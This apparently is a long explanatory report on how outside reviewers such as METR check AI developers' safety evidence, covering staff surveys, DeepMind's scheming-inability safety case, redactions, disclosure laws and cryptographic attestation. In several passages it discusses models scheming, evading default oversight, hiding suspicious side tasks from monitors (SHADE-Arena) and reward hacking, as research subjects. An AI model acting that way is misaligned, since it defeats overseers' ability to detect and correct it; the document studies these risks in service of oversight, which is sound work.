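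METR also thought the survey's wording might nudge staff towards answers that understated the model's capabilities, though it did not object to telling them the survey's purpose. The questionnaire was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its introduction described it as a main input on "ruling out or in ASL-4", a level at which Anthropic requires stronger safeguards. The table with the crucial question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

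Anthropic's follow-up had a similar weakness, because the company contacted only the people whose answers implied higher risk. Suppose that 4 of 16 people think a model could do the job, and that a quarter of each group misread the question. One of the 4 says "unlikely" by mistake, and 3 of the other 12 say "likely" by mistake, so the survey records 6 "likely" answers. If the company follows up with only those 6, it corrects the 3 mistaken answers and reports 3 "likely" answers. If it follows up with everyone, it gets the true figure of 4. The one-sided follow-up brings the count closer to the truth in this example, but it can only lower the count.

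People may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone strongly, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges, not the messages themselves, which would have settled the question. Four of the fifteen "unlikely" answers therefore rest on Anthropic's description of what its employees said.

METR treated the sample size as a minor issue. If Anthropic had chosen 16 people at random and none had said yes, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 17% of its technical staff would say yes. It did not choose them at random, so the survey does not support even that limit.

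A larger sample would not help if staff are bad at judging the question. Based on its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, METR doubts that people's estimates about AI and their own work are well calibrated. It is especially sceptical when people have not used a model for long and have to guess how much better it could perform with improvements. The same 16 people's estimates of how much Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of this spread must come from differences between their jobs, but it is still a reason to doubt the estimates.

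### METR's verdict

METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and that the evidence in the report was "inadequate to establish" its conclusion. It still agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. By then the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research, and METR had its own test results. Anthropic had also privately supplied examples of the model's mistakes and other data, which METR found useful but not sufficient. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

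METR also thought the survey asked about too narrow a danger. AI could speed up research enormously without fully replacing researchers, for example if models ran and analysed every experiment while people chose the overall direction. Sixteen answers about replacing an entry-level researcher would not rule this out, however carefully they were recorded.

Anthropic surveyed its staff again for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and this time the published figures included a dissenting answer. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, 1 of the 18 participants thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

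### What a sound survey record contains

The problems with the Opus 4.6 survey suggest what a developer should keep, and what a reviewer should ask to see:

- A list of everyone invited, how the developer chose them, who replied, and how long each person had used which snapshot.
- The questionnaire exactly as staff saw it, including the title, the introduction and every answer option.
- A dated note, written before the survey, of which results would count against the safety claim.
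- The original answers, with one row per person and a code in place of each name.
- A log of every follow-up, with the message, the reply, and the new answer next to the old one. It should also show whom the developer did not contact.
- A separate category for missing and unclear answers.

With this record, the reviewer can recount the original answers, check each change against the messages, and compare the total with the published sentence. The reviewer can also calculate a worst case by returning every changed or missing answer to the person's first choice. For Opus 4.6, the worst case is that 5 of 16 people (31%) thought a replacement likely or already possible. If a conclusion still holds at 31%, the reviewer can skip the messages because the conclusion doesn't depend on the follow-up, but the reviewer needs to read them if it holds only at zero.

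Most of this takes little effort, and some of it could be public. METR saw the questions for the Opus 4.6 survey only in correspondence, but Anthropic has published the full questionnaire for a different survey, the *Claude at Work Survey*. It asks about each person's experience, team, balance of research and engineering, and use of AI, which would help a reviewer judge the answers. It also starts by asking for the person's name. When a model's release may depend on the answers, it would be better for someone outside the management chain to keep the list of names, so that the developer could send follow-up questions without knowing who gave which answer.

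Developers should also have evidence that doesn't come from asking staff. METR suggests tracking how efficiently algorithms use computing power and how much a company spends on different inputs to its research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures in four categories, and surveys are only one of the categories. The others include controlled experiments and data on the research process as it happens, which a reviewer can trace back to logs and accounts.

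### Opening the cited sources

A citation is usually the easiest evidence to trace, since anyone can open the source. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro opened the sources cited for the premise that a misaligned model needs both situational awareness and top human-level stealth to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* compares DeepMind's labels for its evidence with what the sources contain.

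The claim that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness is labelled "expert consensus". DeepMind supports it with a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra and a 2024 paper by Richard Ngo and two co-authors. Cotra describes how a model could learn to deceive its overseers by reasoning about its own training. The reviewers found that this supports the need for some awareness in deliberate scheming, but does not establish how much, or how to measure it. DeepMind uses Ngo and colleagues' point that awareness is important for deception, but leaves out their discussion of failures that need no awareness, such as reward hacking, where a model finds an unintended way to score well.

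Two works by four people would be weak evidence of a consensus even if they agreed completely with DeepMind. The case cites three more papers, but as evidence of disagreement about what level and type of awareness a model would need. Two mainly measure awareness without specifying what level is dangerous. The third comes closer to specifying one, but only partially supports DeepMind's threshold. Mary Phuong, the safety case's lead author, also led this earlier paper, so its support is not independent. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the sources show at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

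DeepMind attaches the other label, "threat modelling and examples", to the claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, which is its reason for thinking that an AI would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers found no formal analysis, worked examples, case studies or data behind this claim, only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees, which they call an "intuitive analogy". The comparison holds only if ordinary oversight has been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders, companies watch AI agents at least as closely as staff, and AI resembles people in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind itself questions the last two conditions in its list of doubts about its case, for instance by pointing out that AI can act much faster than people.

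Reviewers can check citations in the same way in any safety case:

1. Write down the exact claim, including words such as "requires", "basic" and "cannot".
2. Find the passage in the source that is supposed to support it. If the developer can't identify one, treat the claim as having no citation.
3. Compare the strength of the two statements. A source that shows that something matters has not shown that it is necessary.
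4. Read the rest of the source for exceptions that the developer left out.
5. Check who wrote the sources and whether they rely on each other or on the developer.
6. If the label refers to work rather than a publication, such as threat modelling, ask for the document, its date and authors, and the scenarios they considered and rejected.

A reviewer can probably trace most of these sources in an hour each, and should start with the citations that support a premise of the main argument.

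### When a counter-example goes further

The citation check undercuts DeepMind's premise because the cited paper does not show that the claim about oversight is true, though it still could be. Barrett and colleagues also looked for events that would rebut the premise by showing it to be false. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone with privileged access made a change without anything like exceptional stealth, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

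CrowdStrike is the better counter-example. DeepMind does not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of $1 billion for financial losses. Knight Capital lost less than half of that, so its case illustrates how such harm happens but does not strictly rebut the claim. DeepMind could also reply that both events were accidents, while its argument is about deliberate scheming. But the claim in its diagram, that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm", has no exception for accidents. If people reviewing a change can approve a disastrous one that nobody was trying to hide, a scheming model may not need to hide much.

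Without the stealth premise, DeepMind's case would depend only on its premise about situational awareness, which rests on the supposed consensus. The tests for situational awareness are also narrower than they look, because nine of the eleven check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task.

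## Reviewing a case when evidence is withheld

Anyone can read the papers that Google DeepMind cited, but most of the evidence behind a safety case is stored on the developer's servers, and the developer decides who sees it. A reviewer who asks for a transcript and doesn't get one has to find out why, because the reason affects what the reviewer and the public can conclude.

### Why evidence is missing

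Sometimes a reviewer can't see the evidence because it doesn't exist. When Anthropic's filters were off on its contractor platforms, no log was kept of what they would have flagged, so even a reviewer with full access would have no log to read. The only remedy is new evidence, such as Anthropic's later search of the surviving transcripts.

In other cases the reviewer is allowed to see the evidence but not to publish it. The reviewer can then assess it as usual, but readers of the review have to decide how far to trust the reviewer's competence, independence and description of the evidence.

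A developer may also withhold evidence from everyone outside the company. The reviewer then knows no more than any other reader of the safety case, and often can't tell whether the evidence exists. Suppose the invented company with the 200 practice break-ins adds that its model also failed on a second, harder set of networks, but that the results are confidential. The reviewer can at least ask for the date, author and length of the internal write-up, and for a signed statement of what it contains. This would commit the company to specific claims that could turn out to be false, though it wouldn't verify the result.

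| Why the evidence is missing | What the reviewer can conclude | What the reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody made it or kept it | The claim has no support until someone produces new evidence | The same |
| The reviewer may see it but not publish it | Whether it supports the claim | That this reviewer thinks it does, or doesn't |
| Nobody outside may see it | Only that the developer believes it supports the claim | The same |

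Omitted evidence is harder to notice than redacted evidence because it leaves no mark in the text. The automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no redactions for METR to comment on. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. To find omissions, a reviewer should list the evidence behind each important claim and note which items are public.

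### Anthropic's 2025 pilot

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports under several sets of terms. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave a small METR team the report with and without redactions, a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the internal evidence it had used to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy. METR could also question staff in a shared chat channel and talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4.

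METR couldn't examine everything itself, so it wrote an assurance checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm or deny with a short explanation. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant capability. Another was that METR knew about every feature that would substantially change what the model could do. The checklist also included a catch-all question about whether Anthropic was holding back anything else that researchers would consider essential. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

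A checklist of this kind turns evidence that outsiders can't see into statements that insiders can contradict. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the checklist answers, and got permission to interview employees who had not yet seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed one person, whose account contained no substantial inconsistencies with the answers. This is a good method, but one interview is a very small test. If one in five relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong, interviewing one at random would miss the error 80% of the time.

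At least one of Anthropic's first answers was probably wrong. Anthropic initially indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also asked how Anthropic had calculated the growth between models in effective compute, the computing power that training would have needed with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic explained its method, but METR could not directly verify the estimates.

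Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, and METR judged them on four points:

- what kind of information they covered
- whether the stated reasons were right
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's
- whether they were material to METR's disagreements with the report

It is especially useful for a reviewer to say which redactions were material to its assessment, because readers otherwise can't tell a trivial redaction from one that hides the main evidence. METR found that only two of Anthropic's redactions were material: the compute estimates and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. It agreed that Anthropic should withhold them but recommended a public summary of what they were, which Anthropic added.

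Before publication, Anthropic checked METR's review for confidential information under a mutual non-disclosure agreement and made no changes. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not have been robust against a developer trying to game the review.

### The Opus 4.6 review and its veto

METR again received the unredacted report and a draft of the internal review for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, some over several rounds of messages. Anthropic redacted five passages from the public report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing them would have downsides for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

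Some of the private answers seem more important than the redacted passages. Anthropic told METR that its automatic scan for training environments that rewarded a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the environments, and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. It also told METR about methodological problems in its experiments on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 had probably done worse at this than Anthropic reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide such tasks, but thought it slightly more likely that Anthropic's other experiments contained undiscovered mistakes.

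Anthropic's report contained neither fact, and METR did not assess whether the report should have included them. Repeated questioning also failed to uncover every problem. METR's March review accepted that all five dissenters in the staff survey had changed their answers, but later correspondence showed that this was wrong.

METR also dropped some of its objections because of what Anthropic told it privately. For example, it had wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained the cause in correspondence, and METR marked the issue as resolved. Readers know the explanation satisfied METR, but they can't tell whether it would satisfy anyone else.

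Anthropic revised its report after reading a draft of METR's review, so METR published one review of each version. The second review lists two fewer significant issues and six fewer minor ones. In an accompanying note, METR (2026) recommends reading the first, which assesses the report as METR originally received it. Other reviewers should also publish both reviews, because a reader with only the final one would not know how many problems Anthropic had fixed because an outside reviewer pointed them out.

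Under the terms of this review, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's text or veto publication. It didn't use the veto. METR rephrased one minor point, about changes in training since the previous model, and said it wanted to limit Anthropic's future redaction rights.

A developer's veto over a review can distort what the public reads even if it is never used, because a reviewer who fears it may soften the draft. It also lets the developer suppress an unfavourable review without the public knowing there was one. Anthropic reduced this second risk by allowing METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so people would have known to ask why if no review had appeared.

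### Access in the second half of 2026

Anthropic's access terms did not simply become more open after March. For the September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic also supplied most of the evidence, mainly scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, along with background on earlier models. METR added a few tests of its own during ten business days of access to the model.

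In October, METR published a review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings from Anthropic's August risk report. The title of such a review doesn't show how much evidence the reviewer saw. A reviewer who sees only the report can find a missing step in an argument or two inconsistent figures, but is unlikely to learn about a problem the developer left out, such as a scan that failed on 4% of environments. A developer who cites a review should therefore state what evidence the reviewer had access to.

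Also in October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic can still redact certain sensitive findings. However, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (Akinai Kanehiro, 春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

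### The November 2026 assessment

On November 5, METR published its deepest look at Anthropic so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That is roughly 28 person-weeks, compared with about 16 for the outside review of DeepMind's safety case. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

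*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw benchmark scores and training metrics for unreleased models. It neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves, so it could not rerun the tests behind those scores.

| | 2025 pilot | Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Acceleration assessment, November 2026 |
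|---|---|---|---|
| Material seen | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, evidence on autonomy | Unredacted report, draft internal review | Private risk report, internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff and AI use |
| Questions | A checklist, five follow-up topics, one interview to check the answers | More than two dozen points | About fifteen interviews |
| Anthropic's rights over METR's text | Review for confidential information | Redaction and a general veto | Redaction of any non-public information |
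| Effect on the published text | No changes | One minor point rephrased | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

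Readers can see only part of the support for METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that other AI developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either in the table or in the main text, but admits that some are hard to describe clearly without revealing what was redacted.

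A table like this lets readers sort the conclusions by how much they depend on hidden evidence, which a general assurance doesn't. METR's earlier study of four AI companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), says in one sentence that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. That was enough there because readers could treat the public text as nearly complete, but it would not have been enough in November.

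The public evidence for the speed-up comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny gives METR's main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate of growth, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Outsiders can challenge these figures, but they would find it much harder to challenge METR's overall judgement of "about twice", or the 80%, because both draw on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

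METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had multiple plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions more serious. Brinsa reports that METR's own team was not unanimous about the speed-up. When experts who have seen everything disagree, a reader needs the evidence to know which of them to believe. The public would lose little by relying on METR if the hidden evidence were one clear measurement that any competent reviewer would read the same way. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

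### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements about the same speed-up. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

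The public sentence may well be true, since the estimate of 1.97 is less than 2, but the gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty. If the estimate's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the real figure is above 2 is about 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was more likely too high, which would lower that chance somewhat. Still, few readers of "not yet by a factor of 2" would guess that Anthropic called the opposite plausible in its private version.

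Confidentiality can't explain the difference, because "roughly two" would not have helped a competitor train a model any more than "less than two" did. The evidence chain broke when Anthropic turned an uncertain estimate into a firm one in the published text. A reviewer with both versions should therefore compare them sentence by sentence for changes in certainty as well as missing passages.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

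### Are the reasons for secrecy good enough?

Developers have some good reasons to withhold evidence. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to give evaluators deep access and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster.

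One reason to withhold evidence is safety, since anyone who worries that AI research is moving too fast should hesitate to publish instructions for speeding it up. This argument is strongest for methods, such as a new training technique, and weaker for results, such as how much faster a benchmark score is rising. But even a result can help a competitor if it shows that an expensive approach has worked.

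The company that decides whether a redaction is necessary also benefits commercially from it. In the two earlier reviews, METR said publicly that it found Anthropic's redactions reasonable. In November, according to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. A developer's statement that a passage would help competitors is weaker support for redacting it than the same statement from a reviewer who has read the passage.

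Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, thinks evaluators should aim to publish as much of their evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for anyone to rely on expert verdicts. Outsiders may have to trust that METR isn't lying, but they shouldn't also have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

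Cotra gives three benefits of publishing the evidence. AI companies could learn from each other's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which is hard to arrange privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from speed, could help set standards. The public could also judge the evaluators, since an overly friendly one is hard to spot from a verdict alone. Cotra accepts that some redactions are necessary. METR's Hugging Face report, for example, included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

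Anthropic and Cotra disagree less than it may seem, because their best arguments concern different evidence. A developer such as Anthropic could accept both arguments by publishing details of how it monitors its agents, which might make competitors safer, and withholding details of how it trains them, which might only make competitors faster. The choice is harder when the same evidence could make competitors both safer and faster, as is probably true of measurements of how much AI speeds up research.

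### Can readers trust the reviewer?

The more evidence a developer withholds from the public, the more the public has to rely on the people who have seen it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is not meaningfully independent, does not have enough staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants.

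A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a reviewer's ties to the developer could weaken an endorsement as evidence. Suppose a careful reviewer endorses 95% of sound safety cases and 10% of unsound ones. An endorsement is then 9.5 times as likely for a sound case as for an unsound one, and a reader who initially saw a 20% chance that the case was unsound would lower that to 2.6%. If there is also a 20% chance that the reviewer's ties would lead it to endorse anything, the ratio drops to about 3.4, and the reader's estimate falls only to 6.8%.

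An objection is equally strong evidence whether or not the reviewer might be biased towards endorsement, because a reviewer who endorses everything never objects. In this example, an objection is 18 times as likely for an unsound case as for a sound one either way. METR's view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold is therefore better evidence than its agreement that the risk was low. METR's record of published disagreements also makes it less likely that it endorses everything, though it could still be too lenient on the largest questions.

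Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. METR needs access to do this work, and Anthropic can withdraw it. Money seems to be a smaller problem, since METR took no payment for the November assessment and reports having raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic lists independence as a requirement for evaluators, who should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator with a desk, a laptop and a login from the company comes close to operational dependence, even if nobody there mentions it.

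Removing the developer's veto only partly solves this problem. In March, Anthropic could have stopped METR's review, but it changed almost nothing. In November, it used its right to redact to remove most of the best evidence. A reader should look at what the developer actually removed as well as the rights in the contract. This is possible because METR has the right to disclose redactions.

### Controlled disclosure

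A developer can show different amounts of evidence to different people, which is a middle course between publishing everything and asking the public to trust one reviewer. METR suggested this in a June 2025 note. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, an automatic summary of the note, says the options include sharing information with government bodies, external researchers or trusted intermediaries. Vishwarupe and colleagues' disclosure scheme follows the same idea at its middle level, where a confidential panel or approved auditors see the material.

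The invented company could use such a scheme for its practice break-ins. It has a good reason not to publish the transcripts, because they contain working attack techniques, but it could still publish the test plan, the scoring rule and the list of runs with their results. Two reviewers from separate organisations could read the transcripts, recount the successes and publish their totals without consulting each other. A government institute could hold the complete record in case someone later disputes the count. Each reviewer should also publish a list of what they asked for and did not get.

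With two reviewers, the public depends less on the judgement of either. A second reviewer would have been particularly useful for evidence like that in METR's November assessment, where the disagreement was about interpretation. If a second team had independently reached "about twice" from the same hidden data, readers would have had some reason to think that METR's reading was not peculiar to METR.

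A developer can often publish a range or a rounded figure instead of an exact number. It can also agree to release redacted evidence after a fixed period, since a training method that gives a company an advantage this year may be common knowledge in two years. Some technical methods would reveal even less, such as double-blind tests, which hide the questions from the developer and the model from the tester.

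Under controlled disclosure, each additional reader could leak the evidence, and attackers target evaluators too. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. METR also warned in a 2025 note that developers who must share whatever they discover may decide not to look. Reviewers can counter this by agreeing with the developer in advance on which tests it will run, so that a missing result is easy to notice.

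### What authorities can demand

All of these arrangements need the developer's consent. The European Union has gone furthest in replacing consent with legal powers. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model through the provider's API or other technical means, including source code.

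A provider that refuses a request for information from the Commission, or supplies incorrect or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It must protect trade secrets in what it receives, so a provider can't refuse a request just because the material is commercially sensitive.

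Developers who sign the EU's code of practice also agree to give the Commission's AI Office a report on the risks of each of their most capable models. They may redact it only where national security law requires them to. They need to publish only a summarised version, and only where doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This makes it a legal duty to mark what is missing and why, which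 is one of the better practices in METR's reviews. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 doesn't give California the EU's power to inspect a model or its source code. It does cover models used only internally, since large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's powers over such models are less certain, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both laws are therefore weakest on evidence like the internal data in METR's November assessment, much of which concerned models Anthropic had not released.

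## Using technical proof of what was run

An authority that can demand a developer's records, or a reviewer who works in the developer's office, still has to decide whether those records are true. Signed logs, specialised hardware and cryptographic proofs can settle part of that question without relying on the developer's word. They still require trust in someone else, such as a chip maker, and a reviewer should know who that is.

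### Signed, append-only logs

A signed log is the cheapest method, and it protects the raw record. After each run, the harness stores the transcript and computes a hash of it together with the hash of the previous entry:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, transcript n)

The company signs hₙ with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Every hash depends on all the earlier ones, so an engineer who edits transcript 57 changes h₅₇ and every hash after it.

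The chain alone would not stop a dishonest company, because it holds the key and could recompute and re-sign everything from entry 57 onwards. The company therefore has to regularly give the latest hash to outsiders or publish it. Once a reviewer has h₂₀₀, the company can't alter any of the first 200 entries without producing a different h₂₀₀.

If the invented company's harness had also written an entry at the start of each run, the log would have shown all 231 practice break-in runs, including the 31 the analyst discarded. But a run that bypassed the harness would leave no entry, and if the harness recorded the wrong snapshot, the log would preserve the mistake, so the reviewer has to trust whoever controls the software that writes the entries.

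In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reported it had begun signing all its internal token traffic, the pieces of text its models take in and produce. The signatures have revealed one fault, which the company describes as extremely rare and benign. This suggests the check works on real traffic, though one accidental fault is little evidence of how it would perform against a deliberate attack.

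The same technique could cover more of the evidence chain. Sharif proposes a sequence of signed records, each referring to the one before, that runs from a model's training data to its individual outputs. The proposal is an Internet-Draft by an individual, not an adopted standard.

### Trusted execution environments

A reviewer may want evidence of what the computer ran, in addition to a log of what someone recorded. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can supply that evidence. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines an enclave as an isolated environment within a computer system that encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. An enclave is meant to stop the machine's owner from reading the data inside, and from running a different program and returning false results.

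Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an outsider can check what an enclave is running:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing control to it. These hashes, called measurements, cover everything from the firmware to the test program.
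3. The reviewer sends the enclave a random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number and the measurements, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The reviewer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares each measurement with the value expected for the approved software.
5. If everything matches, the reviewer sends the test data through an encrypted channel tied to that report.

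The comparison in step 4 requires the reviewer to know which software each hash belongs to. The best solution is a reproducible build, where anyone who compiles the published source code gets a bit-for-bit identical program and therefore the same hash. Reviewers who can't do this themselves can rely on someone else's rebuild. If the developer has substituted different software, one honest person can expose it by rebuilding the program from the published source and publishing the mismatch.

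An enclave can secure the first two links of the evidence chain, the system tested and the test run. If it also scores the answers and signs the result, it secures the analysis too. The reviewer has to trust the chip manufacturer, which controls the signing certificates and writes firmware that outsiders can't inspect. The reviewer also has to believe that the manufacturer and the machine's operator are not colluding.

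Enclaves also typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting on verifying AI development. A developer that runs an enclave in its own data centre has unlimited physical access to it, so an attestation from a machine in someone else's data centre is better evidence.

### The Attestable Audits prototype

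Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system at the University of Cambridge that combines an enclave with a public log. The auditor uploads encrypted test code and data, and the developer uploads encrypted weights, so neither has to show its material to the other. The enclave runs the test and publishes an attestation that binds the hashes of the model, the code and the data to the result.

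The design also checks the model after the audit, when customers use it. A second enclave fetches the published attestation, hashes the weights it has just loaded, and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the attestation. The customer receives a signed statement that links the model, its audit score, the prompt and the reply. This would let outsiders confirm that the model answering them is the one that was evaluated, which none of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey lets them do.

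The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors (CPUs). The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with its weights quantised to 4 bits (stored at low precision) to save memory. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a test of general knowledge; a summarisation test; and ToxicChat, a test for toxic replies. They repeated the runs without an enclave, on CPUs and on a graphics processor (GPU).

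| Set-up | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, GPU | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper's introduction puts the cost of inference in the enclave at 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. The first figure correctly compares the enclave with an ordinary run on the same number of cores (5.80/2.61). But the second compares an ordinary CPU run with a GPU run (2.61/0.12), neither of which used an enclave. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80/0.12). The paper's later discussion describes the 21.7 correctly, so the mistake arose when the researchers summarised their analysis. Readers can find the error quickly because the researchers published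 the prices.

Most of the extra cost came from the hardware rather than the enclave's protection. The enclave was only about 10% slower than the ordinary run on four cores. Most of the factor of 2.2 came from renting a machine that cost twice as much per hour, and most of the factor of 48 came from using CPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps 5 times with GPUs that support enclaves. Trask and colleagues, who used such a GPU, cite less than 5% extra computing.

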